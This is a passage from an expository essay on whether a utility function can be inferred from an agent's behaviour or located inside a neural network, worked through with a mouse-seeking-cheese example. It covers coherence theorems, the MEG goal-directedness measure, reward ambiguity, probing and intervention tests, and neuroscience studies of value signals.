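The new numbers obey the same averaging rule and rank all events in the same order, even if we divide these two events into finer ones. So the same preferences fit a mouse that gives cheese a probability of 1/2 and a mouse that gives it 3/4. Bolker's theorem rules out this ambiguity only when utilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound. For any other agent, an observer can't determine the probabilities from its ranking of events alone.

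## Telling an informative fit from one that any behaviour would pass

If utility functions can score whole histories, every behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah shows this for any policy $\pi$ that picks a single action in each situation. His function gives one point for each step at which the agent does what $\pi$ would do. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets the point every time, so no policy can score higher, provided no history ends early.

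A reader pointed out that the construction can fail when histories end early. Suppose $\pi$ leads the mouse into a deadly trap at step three. The mouse could then earn more points by disobeying $\pi$ once to avoid the trap, then following it for the rest of a long life. We can prevent this by scoring the history as a whole. Let $u_\pi(h)=1$ if every action in history $h$ is the one $\pi$ would have taken, and $u_\pi(h)=0$ otherwise. A single departure from $\pi$ now makes the score 0, so no policy can do better than $\pi$.

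The mouse that paid three tokens in trades to get back its own cheese maximises such a function, as do a mouse that always flees the smell of cheese and a mouse that only twitches.

A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin needs a different function. The expected utility of a randomising policy is an average over policies that don't randomise, so at least one of those does at least as well. The coin-tossing mouse can therefore be optimal only if it ties with the policies it mixes. A constant function, which gives every history the same utility, makes all policies tie, so it fits this mouse and every other agent.

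Neither function helps an observer predict what the agent will do. We need to know $\pi$ before we can write down $u_\pi$, so $u_\pi$ adds nothing to what we could already predict from $\pi$, and the constant function gives no predictions. A fit is informative only if some behaviour would have failed it. The axiom tests met this condition because the experimenter decided in advance that the outcomes were cheese, crumbs and nothing, so two choices could conflict.

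### Scoring only where the agent ends up

One remedy is to restrict what the utility function can score. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell consider an agent that sees the state of its world, knows exactly which state each action leads to, and values only the state at some final time.

Suppose a mouse lives in a kitchen, a nest and a cellar, with a door between each pair of rooms. Every hour it stays or moves, and only the room it is in at midnight has any value. If the mouse always stays put, it stays in the kitchen when it could have gone to the nest, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the nest. It also stays in the nest when it could have gone to the kitchen, so the two must be worth the same. The same reasoning applies to the cellar, so all three rooms are worth the same and only a constant utility function fits.

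The theorem is that some policies fit no values except constant ones, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices force all the final states to be equal. The proof has six steps:

1. Start from the values of the final states and work backwards. A state one hour before the end is worth as much as the best final state within reach, and so on back to the start.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest worth available.
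3. Suppose two states at the same hour both offer a choice between $A$ and $B$, and the policy picks $A$ from one and $B$ from the other. If the policy is optimal, $A$ and $B$ must be worth the same.
4. Follow the policy from $A$ and from $B$ to the end. An optimal policy reaches the best final state available, so the two final states it reaches must have the same value.
5. These equalities chain together. If they link every final state, the values are constant.
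6. If they don't, put final states that must be equal into groups, merging any groups that the policy's choices rank in a circle. Number the remaining groups so that the policy never ends in a lower one when it could have reached a higher one. The policy is optimal for those numbers, which are not constant.

The proof works only if the earlier rewards are zero. If we could also reward the mouse for what it does at nine o'clock, we could make the reward for each actual move large enough to outweigh anything at midnight, and every policy would be optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence rules out some behaviour for agents that optimise things far from their current decision. A mouse that fails the test might still be maximising something more immediate, such as its comfort over the next hour.

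If the mouse has one move left before midnight, a policy assigns a next room to each of the three rooms, so there are 27 policies. The theorem excludes only the 6 that lead from the three starting rooms to three different final rooms. The other 21 pass, mostly because two rooms can tie for the highest value. If we forbid ties, the only policies that pass are the three that always choose the same room, whether the kitchen, the nest or the cellar. With ten rooms, the theorem excludes about 0.04% of policies if ties are allowed, and all but one in a billion if they are forbidden. Most of the theorem's power to exclude policies therefore comes from ruling out indifference, but a real agent may well be indifferent between many outcomes.

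The result also depends on how we describe the final state. Suppose the floor is dusty and the midnight state includes the mouse's tracks. The mouse that always stays put now maximises a function that gives 1 to a floor without tracks and 0 to any other. As with rewards per step, if the state records enough of the past, the restriction rules out no behaviour.

Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. If the mouse can't tell which room it is in, the second step no longer makes sense, because the mouse can't choose based on the value of states it can't identify. A commenter adds that the theorem assumes values over outcomes, whereas coherence arguments usually have to derive them from preferences.

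### Testing the function in new situations

An observer can also test a utility function by writing it down before changing the environment. If the function is "cheese is worth 1", the mouse should reverse its moves when someone crosses the tunnels. The mouse with the card doesn't reverse them, so the function is wrong for that mouse.

This doesn't rule out $u_\pi$. If $\pi$ is "follow the smell", then $u_\pi$ correctly predicts that the mouse with the card will follow the smell through the crossed tunnels. A successful forecast in a new situation shows that the observer has described the behaviour well, but it is evidence of a goal only if the function scores something other than the actions it is supposed to explain.

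As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that adapts when the mechanisms of its environment change. The maximising mouse fits this definition, but the mouse with the card does not. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a mechanism. The same causal model of a mouse and some cheese can be drawn with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and Kenton's algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

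### Asking for a function shorter than the policy

The function $u_\pi$ contains a copy of the policy, plus an instruction to check each action against it, so it can't make the behaviour any easier to describe. But "cheese is worth 1", together with a general method of planning, might replace a card with two million lines.

Suppose the rule "follow the smell" takes 8 bits to write down, and the goal "get cheese", with its planner, takes 10. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, the rule starts out four times as probable as the goal. Both predict the same moves in an ordinary corridor, so watching the mouse there doesn't change the odds. Then someone crosses the tunnels and the mouse reverses. The rule now needs an exception. If that brings it to 13 bits, the goal becomes eight times as probable as the rule.

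*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau and colleagues, makes a comparison of this kind. According to MacDermott and colleagues, it gives simpler utility functions more initial weight and assumes that an agent usually takes its best action but occasionally takes a random one. It then calculates the probability that the system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device".

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily exceed the three bits that separate the hypotheses here. Simplicity is much more convincing when the function is thousands of bits shorter than the policy.

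### What a good fit leaves open

Suppose a function passes all these tests. Many others will pass as well, even apart from those that only rescale it.

Some differ by a shaping term, the difference in potential mentioned in the opening section. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, the term adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the mouse starts two squares from the cheese, reaching the cheese earns 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for the middle square and 0 elsewhere:

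| Move | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| start to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| middle to cheese | 1 | −4 |
| middle to start | 0 | −5 |

Going straight to the cheese is worth $0.9\times1=0.9$ with the original rewards and $4.5+0.9\times(-4)=0.9$ with the new ones. Pacing between the start and the middle is worth 0 with both. The added terms cancel along any route, so both reward functions have the same optimal policy however the squares are connected. But someone who recovered the rewards in the right-hand column might conclude that the mouse loves the middle square and hates reaching the cheese.

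Other ambiguities disappear when the environment changes. A reward for moving towards the smell and a reward for cheese favour the same behaviour in an ordinary corridor but different behaviour in crossed tunnels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises which reward functions remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data of a given kind, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories. It then examines whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the observer's intended use of the reward. Someone who only wants the best route to the cheese can ignore the shaping term, but anyone who plans to cross the tunnels needs to know whether the reward is for the smell or the cheese.

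A deeper ambiguity arises if we don't know how competently the agent pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns rewards into actions. Many pairs produce the same policy:

| Planner | Reward for cheese |
|---|---|
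| chooses the plan with the highest total reward | +1 |
| chooses the plan with the lowest total reward | −1 |
| does what this mouse does, whatever the reward | any number |

The mouse may want cheese, may hate cheese and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or may have no preference that affects its behaviour. Each explanation pairs a preference with a way of acting on it, and all three pairs make the same predictions in every environment, so testing the mouse in new situations can't separate them. Simplicity doesn't settle it either, since the first two pairs differ only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with a reasonable preference for simple pairs, we can't distinguish the true pair from others that would lead us badly astray. For example, an assistant that wrongly believed the mouse hated cheese would hide it. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions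 about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply.

This ambiguity is a bigger problem for someone who wants to help the mouse than for someone who wants to predict it, since all the pairs give the same forecast. It is also a weaker objection to the claim here, because anyone who says that the mouse tries to make its expected utility high has already chosen the planner in the top row. But the ambiguity returns if the mouse can make mistakes. A mouse that leaves the cheese whenever the floor is cold may be a maximiser that gets distracted, or it may dislike eating with cold feet.

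### Unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's utility function may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its present environment. The observer sees all the data from that environment and tries to predict what the agent will do in another.

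Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Each patient's blood pressure is good or bad, and the outcome scores 1 or 0. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure:

| Treatment | Good pressure, outcome 1 | Good pressure, outcome 0 | Average outcome, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0.6 |

The AI therefore prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. We can't tell from the data how this would affect the 60% whose pressure was bad. If all of them did badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0, the averages would be 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. If the reverse happened, they would be 1 and 0.2. The advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8, depending on the AI's model of the body, and both extremes fit everything the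 AI has done so far.

Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling out an action. When the agent has no other information about the case, some alternative must do better than the action even if, in all the unseen cases, the alternative does as badly as possible and the action as well as possible. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 50%, treatment 1 would average at least 0.72 and treatment 0 at most 0.55, so we could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. If the condition fails, there are always two models of the world that fit the data and recommend different actions.

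This result takes the utility as given, so it limits what we can infer about beliefs and later choices, although Arghal and colleagues cite it as a strict limit on inferring goals. An observer who also has to guess the goal is in a worse position, because if the AI switched to treatment 0, they couldn't tell whether it wanted something else or had a different model of the body.

More varied tests can reduce the uncertainty about an agent's beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about an agent with a known utility function that faces a large family of changes to its environment. Some changes fix a variable, some flip it, and some hide part of what the agent normally sees. The agent knows which change is in force. If its policy is close to optimal under every change, then for almost all environments that meet certain conditions, its choices reveal an approximate causal model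 of everything relevant to its utility. The model is exact if the policy is exactly optimal. Few observers will be able to run that many tests, and they would still need to know the utility function beforehand.

### Measuring the fit

So far, a utility function has either fitted an agent's behaviour or not, but real agents make mistakes. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the measure that gave the 80% mouse its score of 0.19 in the opening section. MacDermott and colleagues base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

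To apply it, we need to know what behaviour a utility function predicts for an agent that isn't perfect. For each level of expected utility an agent could reach, MEG uses the policy that reaches it with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. In the environments the authors study, these policies form a family $\pi_\beta$, where $\beta$ measures competence. For a single decision,

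$$\pi_\beta(a\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta E[u\mid a,o]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta E[u\mid a',o]}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal policy. Negative values describe agents that do worse than chance. The score is the average log probability that the best of these policies assigns to the agent's actions, compared with random guessing among the $|A|$ available actions:

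$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\;E_\pi\Big[\sum_i\big(\log\pi_\beta(a_i\mid h_i)+\log|A|\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_i$ is whatever the agent knows when it chooses $a_i$.

For the mouse, cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1, so the predicted probability of moving towards the smell is $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$. The mouse moves towards the smell 80% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Predicted chance of moving towards the smell | Score |
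|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\ln 2\approx0.69$ | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.13 |

The best prediction has $\beta=\ln2$, which gives an expected utility of 0.6, the same as the mouse's. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$, which is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) higher than the $\ln0.5\approx-0.69$ from random guessing. For a mouse that never errs, this difference reaches its maximum, $\ln2\approx0.69$. The bottom row shows that overestimating the mouse's competence can give worse predictions than assuming it tosses a coin.

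The score also measures evidence. Ten moves by the 80% mouse provide 1.9 nats on average, or odds of about 7 to 1 for the cheese hypothesis over a coin toss.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. If we double the payoffs, the best $\beta$ halves and the predictions stay the same. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 would lose this property. The average log probability for a mouse that never errs would then rise from −0.13 to −0.018 when we doubled the payoffs. The mouse would seem keener on cheese only because we had changed the units. The result also covers negative scale factors, so a mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. They suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

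They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. They scored each policy against the actual reward, and then against the best function of the agent's location alone that a small neural network could find.

In one experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored the optimal policy each time:

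| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The authors attribute the fall in the middle column to success at an easy task being weaker evidence of trying, though the score rises slightly at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward it was optimised for. An observer who chose the better-fitting function would therefore attribute too narrow a goal to the agent. In the top row, the best function found scores lower than the actual reward. The search may miss the best function, so its results are only lower bounds.

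In the other experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. With 10% random moves, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the best function found scored 26.1. At 50% the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. The actual reward's low score at 10% probably reflects the kind of mistakes as well as their number. Under MEG, a competent agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, but this agent was equally likely to make a random move at the edge of the cliff and in the middle of the grid.

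### How the choice of outcomes changes the score

MEG can also take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, as in the right-hand column above. If the class contains every function of the history, it contains $u_\pi$. When $\pi$ is deterministic, only $\pi$ maximises $u_\pi$, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise. As $\beta$ grows, the predicted probability of each action $\pi$ takes approaches 1. Every deterministic policy therefore gets the maximum score, $\log|A|$ for each decision.

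The same thing happens with randomised policies. Let the utility of a history be the sum of $\log\pi(a_i\mid h_i)$ over its steps. With $\beta=1$, the predicted probability of the last action is $e^{\log\pi}=\pi$, and working backwards gives the same result at every earlier step. This utility function predicts the policy perfectly, so the score depends only on how random the policy is.

In the mouse's corridor, the score depends heavily on which outcomes the function can distinguish:

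| Policy | Cheese or no cheese | Left end or right end | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| always follow the smell | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| follow the smell 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| always go left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that wants cheese and the one that always goes left can be told apart in the columns for cheese and for location, but not in the column for whole histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing outcomes that exclude the agent's own actions. They add that scoring a language model against the text it produces would tell us little, because the text is its actions.

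This conflicts with the earlier finding that describing a mouse that cares about real cheese takes a function of its actions as well as its smells, because smells alone don't distinguish spraying its nose from searching for cheese. The observer can avoid the conflict by measuring the cheese directly and scoring the mouse against that measurement. The function is then defined over the world instead of the mouse's observations, and the observer needs facts the mouse may not have.

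The opposite error is to leave out the outcome that matters. An observer who recorded only which end the mouse reached would give a perfect cheese-seeker a score of 0. A low score may therefore mean the observer measured the wrong thing.

MEG also doesn't distinguish ends from means. Suppose being fed next week depends on the mouse's actions only through whether it has cheese tomorrow. Then the mouse scores at least as high for some utility function over having cheese tomorrow as for any utility function over being fed next week. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues assign each of tomorrow's outcomes the average utility of what follows it, the same step that turned a utility for cheese into a utility for histories. Observers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week, but they can't tell from the score whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.

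### Objections to behavioural measures

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on awkward cases, starting with one where there is no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of seeking cheese as any other, so every mouse seems to be pursuing it optimally. But the proof that an agent can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect covers this case, because all policies have the same expected utility. MEG therefore predicts only random behaviour, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so every mouse is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is correct, and it is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since behaviour in a place without cheese provides no evidence about which mice want it.

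Their stone that craves cheese but can't move also scores 0. It has only one thing it can do, and $\log1=0$.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the same proof settles this case, because the mouse makes choices that lead to different states. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy again has the same expected utility and the score is 0. If it can also depend on the route, a mouse that always goes left gets a positive score. So they are right that the answer depends on how we model the situation, but this is again because of the choice of outcomes, not a separate fault in the measure.

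A more serious complaint is that behavioural measures don't separate wanting something from being able to get it. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 whether it has a perfect nose and only a mild interest in cheese or is doing its best with a nose that is wrong a fifth of the time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and colleagues, addresses this. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it measures an agent's abilities in controlled tests, works out the best that an agent with those abilities could do, and compares this with what the agent does. The 80% mouse is fully using its ability if it identifies the right side in 80% of smelling tests, but is holding back if it identifies the right side every time. The method requires the mouse to try its best in the smelling tests, and a mouse with little interest in cheese may not.

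None of the propositions about MEG helps decide how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard compare winning a tennis match with winning it by a certain margin, and ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. An experimenter can separate any two such descriptions by finding a situation where they imply different actions. But there is always a finer description to try, so experiments can only show that a utility function predicts better than the alternatives tested so far.

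The last behavioural objection is that MEG is undefined when two agents' decisions depend on each other, because the causal diagram then contains a loop. For example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each watches the other while deciding where to go. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases by assuming that both mice play an equilibrium, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

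If the second mouse follows a fixed policy and the two take turns, we can treat it as part of the environment and score the first mouse as usual. But if both mice adapt to each other, the score may become worthless once the second mouse learns from their encounters, because the first then faces a different environment. MEG measures behaviour only in the situations the agent meets, so two policies that differ only in their opening move can receive very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals might show which outcomes it is pursuing, in a way that still holds after such changes. However, Rajcic and Søgaard report that their attempt to read tasks from the weights of small networks did no better than chance.

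## Deciding whether a network contains the function

The mouse with a long enough card passes every behavioural test that the maximiser passes. Anyone who claims that a network contains its utility function therefore has to look inside the network and know which of its many numbers would count.

### Whether the inside matters

Many economists would say that the network doesn't contain the function. Milton Friedman compared people who make economic choices to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites this comparison and observes that economists usually claim only that people choose as if they computed values, whereas neuroscientists who study choice have tended to assume that the brain really computes them.

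Daniel Dennett, whose view of goals underlies MEG, went further than Friedman. He held that if attributing a goal to a system reliably predicts its behaviour, there is no deeper fact to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that several different attributions can then be equally correct, if each predicts well in its own context. On Dennett's view, the mouse with a complete card wants cheese just as much as the maximiser does.

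Realists about utility think a theory of choice describes something real in the agent, a reading Okasha called mentalistic. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend this position in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They argue that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as physicists treat electrons, which nobody observes directly but the best theories require. They also reject the view that we should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. So a realist can believe an agent has a utility function without expecting any particular neuron or activation to carry it, which makes the internal claim stronger than realism.

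Dennett's view is enough for someone who only wants to predict an agent in familiar conditions, but the difference between the two mice matters when someone edits them. If an engineer sets the utility of cheese to zero in the maximiser, that one change removes the appeal of every route to cheese. The other mouse has no such number, so the engineer would have to rewrite its card line by line.

### Four assumptions

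Suppose we can read a number $z(h)$ from the network whenever it considers outcome $h$. To get from "the function $u$ represents this agent's preferences" to "the network contains $u$", we need four assumptions:

1. Tracking: $z(h)=a\,u(h)+b$, with $a$ positive.
2. Control: changing $z$ changes the network's choices in the way that the same change in $u$ would predict.
3. Sharing: the same quantity, read in the same way, does this job in different situations.
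4. Combination: the network combines $z$ with predictions of where each action leads.

The list resembles one for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which proposes that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to decide what to output. Utility has no counterpart to accuracy, because an experimenter can check a supposed belief that Paris is in France against a map, but can check a supposed utility for crumbs only against the agent's own choices.

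### Reward, utility, value and action score

Several numbers in and around a network look like utilities. Suppose a mouse stands at a junction. The left passage leads straight to crumbs. The right one leads to an empty room, where the mouse can go on to cheese or turn back and get nothing. During training, the designer gave a reward of 1 for cheese, 0.4 for crumbs and 0 for everything else. The trained mouse goes right 75% of the time, and once in the room it goes on to the cheese 80% of the time. In preference tests, it is indifferent between crumbs for certain and a 0.6 chance of cheese.

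| Quantity | What it describes | Numbers for this mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | one step, as the designer scored it | cheese 1, crumbs 0.4, entering the room 0 |
| Utility | an outcome, as the mouse ranks it | cheese 1, crumbs 0.6, nothing 0 |
| Value | a situation, given what the mouse will do next | room 0.8, junction 0.7 |
| Action score | an action, as the network weighs it | right 1.1, left 0 |

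The room's value is $0.8\times1=0.8$, and the junction's value is $0.25\times0.4+0.75\times0.8=0.7$. The action scores produce the mouse's behaviour at the junction, because $e^{1.1}/(e^{1.1}+e^{0})\approx0.75$.

Crumbs have a reward of 0.4 and a utility of 0.6 because the mouse has come to like them more than the designer intended. The value of the room depends on the mouse's habits as well as on rewards, so it would rise to 1 if the mouse stopped turning back, even with every reward and utility unchanged. The action scores carry even less information, since adding 5 to both would not change the mouse's behaviour. An experimenter who finds a number in the network that is 0.8 in the room and 0.7 at the junction has found a value and still has to look for the utilities.

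Any policy with some randomness assigns log probabilities to its actions. For the mouse that follows its nose 80% of the time, they are $\ln 0.8\approx-0.22$ for moving towards the smell and $\ln 0.2\approx-1.61$ for moving away. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats log probability as a network's implicit utility, because training a language model raises the log probability of its training text. This suits the paper's purpose of studying how several agents within one network might combine. It can't support the internal claim that the network contains the function, because a card with the rule "smell left: move left with probability 0.8" written on it would give the same log probabilities. The mouse also doesn't maximise log probability, since it would then always take its most probable action and follow its nose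 every time.

The critic is a more serious candidate. Designers often train this part beside the policy to estimate the value of each situation. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it turns out worse. Hayden and Niv give an example in which four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the policy's scores may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These scores no longer show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic can't supply the missing numbers, because it estimates only the value of the whole situation, which is 3 once the policy always takes the third action.

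A designer can also delete the critic after training, and the policy will act as before. If the policy and the critic share some layers, a probe on those layers may well find the value, because training put it there for the critic, but the policy may still not use it.

### Testing tracking and control

To test tracking, an experimenter fits a probe to the network's activations and compares the probe's readings with utilities measured from choices. Suppose the readings are 7 for cheese, 4.6 for crumbs and 1 for nothing. Crumbs are then $(4.6-1)/(7-1)=0.6$ of the way from nothing to cheese, which matches the mouse's preferences. A reading of 6 for crumbs would preserve the order but put them at 0.83, so the probe would fail the test.

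With so few outcomes, however, a probe can succeed on a network that only recognises foods. Suppose one unit is active for cheese, another for crumbs and a third when there is no food. A probe can recover the mouse's utilities perfectly by weighting these units 1, 0.6 and 0, but it can fit an invented ranking equally well with weights of 0, 1 and 0.6. The experimenter can guard against this by fitting the probe on some foods and testing it on others, and by refitting it with the utilities shuffled among the foods. If the probe does as well on the shuffled utilities, the numbers come from its own weights rather than from the network.

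Network activity that passes those checks may still represent some other quantity that rises and falls with utility. Better food may smell stronger, attract more attention or make the mouse run faster. The experimenter can vary these separately from utility, for example by making crumbs smell stronger than cheese, but can never be sure of having thought of them all.

Control is a stricter requirement. Suppose the experimenter edits the activations so that the reading for crumbs rises from 4.6 to 5.8, which corresponds to a utility of 0.8. The mouse should now choose crumbs over a 0.7 chance of cheese, which it would not have done before, but should still turn them down for a 0.9 chance. An edit that merely pushed the mouse to the left would fail this test, because the mouse would take the crumbs even over the 0.9 chance and would keep turning left after the experimenter swapped the two foods.

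Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar test for beliefs, in which researchers flip the activations that supposedly mark a statement as true and check whether the model's answers get worse. They warn that the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs help both liars and honest speakers. Conversely, the effect of changing a utility depends on what the model believes. Raising the utility of crumbs sends the mouse left only if it believes the crumbs are on the left, so the experimenter has to know its beliefs to predict what the edit will do.

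Intervening on a network can give misleading results whether or not the edit changes its behaviour. A large edit may put the network into a state it never enters by itself, and its odd behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it normally works. Edits of the same size in random directions show how much disruption to expect from the size alone. A lack of effect isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold a second copy of the quantity and use that copy to choose.

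### Testing sharing and combination

To test sharing, the experimenter applies a probe fitted in one setting to another without refitting it. Probes for belief have failed this test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe testing probes meant to detect whether a language model treated statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true. On one set of common facts, the probes were right over 80% of the time. When the researchers added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

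A probe can also pass for the wrong reason if the same two properties occur together in both settings. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A probe for "yellow" would transfer to every maze in which cheese was the only yellow thing. They conclude that an agent's surroundings partly determine its goal. For the internal claim, the example is more useful as a reason to test the probe in a maze that contains another yellow object.

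Unlike a set of stored action scores, a utility function can be combined with new knowledge to choose an action. Abel and Ho suggest that this flexible use of goals is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. An experimenter can test for it by making an outcome worthless without retraining the agent. For example, the experimenter could let the junction mouse eat cheese elsewhere until it can't stand any more, then put it back at the junction. If the mouse combines its current utilities with a prediction of where each passage leads, it will go left for the crumbs on its first attempt. If it relies on its stored scores, it will go right 75% of the time until eating the unwanted cheese changes them. The experimenter therefore has to record the mouse's choice before it eats again. For the same reason, an artificial network's weights have to stay fixed during the test.

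In Hayden and Niv's juice example, a policy without utilities does not record which action is second best. If the juice from the third action goes sour, the best response is to switch to the fourth, but the policy scores the other three actions 0, so it does not favour the fourth over the first.

Two kinds of agent could pass this test without planning. A mouse that was sometimes full during training may have learned one set of scores for when it is hungry and another for when it is full. Devaluing the cheese in a new way, such as making it bitter, would reveal this. Another mouse might remember how often each passage has led to each food and multiply those frequencies by its current utilities. This mouse would pass the devaluation test, and it does combine utilities with predictions, but its predictions are fixed, so it would fail if the tunnels were crossed. A third precaution is to check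 that the mouse still runs for crumbs, since a mouse that feels ill may be avoiding effort rather than cheese.

### The dispute over value in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about the same inference for two decades. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that we might expect the nervous system to contain a single scale of value because consistent choices require one and choices arise from computations in the nervous system. The card produces consistent choices without storing a scale, so this reasoning gives us a reason to look for one but doesn't establish that it exists.

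In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported finding such signals in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices and inferred the juices' relative values from the choices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and two of grape juice, for example, it values apple juice twice as much per drop. The researchers then compared these values with the activity of single cells. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises what this line of work found. Some cells' activity varies with the value of one of the juices on offer, others' with which juice the monkey chooses, and a third group's with the value of the chosen juice. The first group could be the input to a decision, and the other two its output.

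The relation between firing and value is close to the one that tracking requires. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of the input cells rises linearly with the value on offer, but the slope depends on the range of values available. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for a juice worth 1 when nothing better is on offer. If the range doubles, the slope halves, and the same juice produces 25 spikes a second. A probe fitted in the first setting would read its value as 0.5. The monkeys' preferences do not change with the range, so something later in the circuit must correct for the rescaling. If a probe fails a transfer test, the quantity may therefore still be present at a new scale, and the experimenter has to find out whether the rest of the network adjusts for it.

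Hayden and Niv doubt that these signals are values. In an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that rescaling could explain this and that other studies found more stable responses, but they think the simpler explanation is that the cells record a preference between the options. In that case the signal would come after the comparison, and we would still not know what the brain had compared.

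Hayden and Niv also point out that a probe may recognise particular items rather than their value. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis trained a classifier on recordings from monkeys that had learned which pictures signalled 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. The classifier could identify the amount on offer, but it might have been distinguishing four familiar prizes. Hayden and Niv propose showing the monkey a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers. If the cells carry value, they should respond as they do to a single 0.10 ml offer. The monkey gets the same amount of juice either way, so the values should match even if each further drop is worth less than the last. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test when they wrote.

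One alternative is that animals often learn action scores directly. In an experiment cited as evidence, by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, and tended to choose the option from the losing pair. This makes sense if they had stored how each option compared with its former partner, but not if they had learned the options' values.

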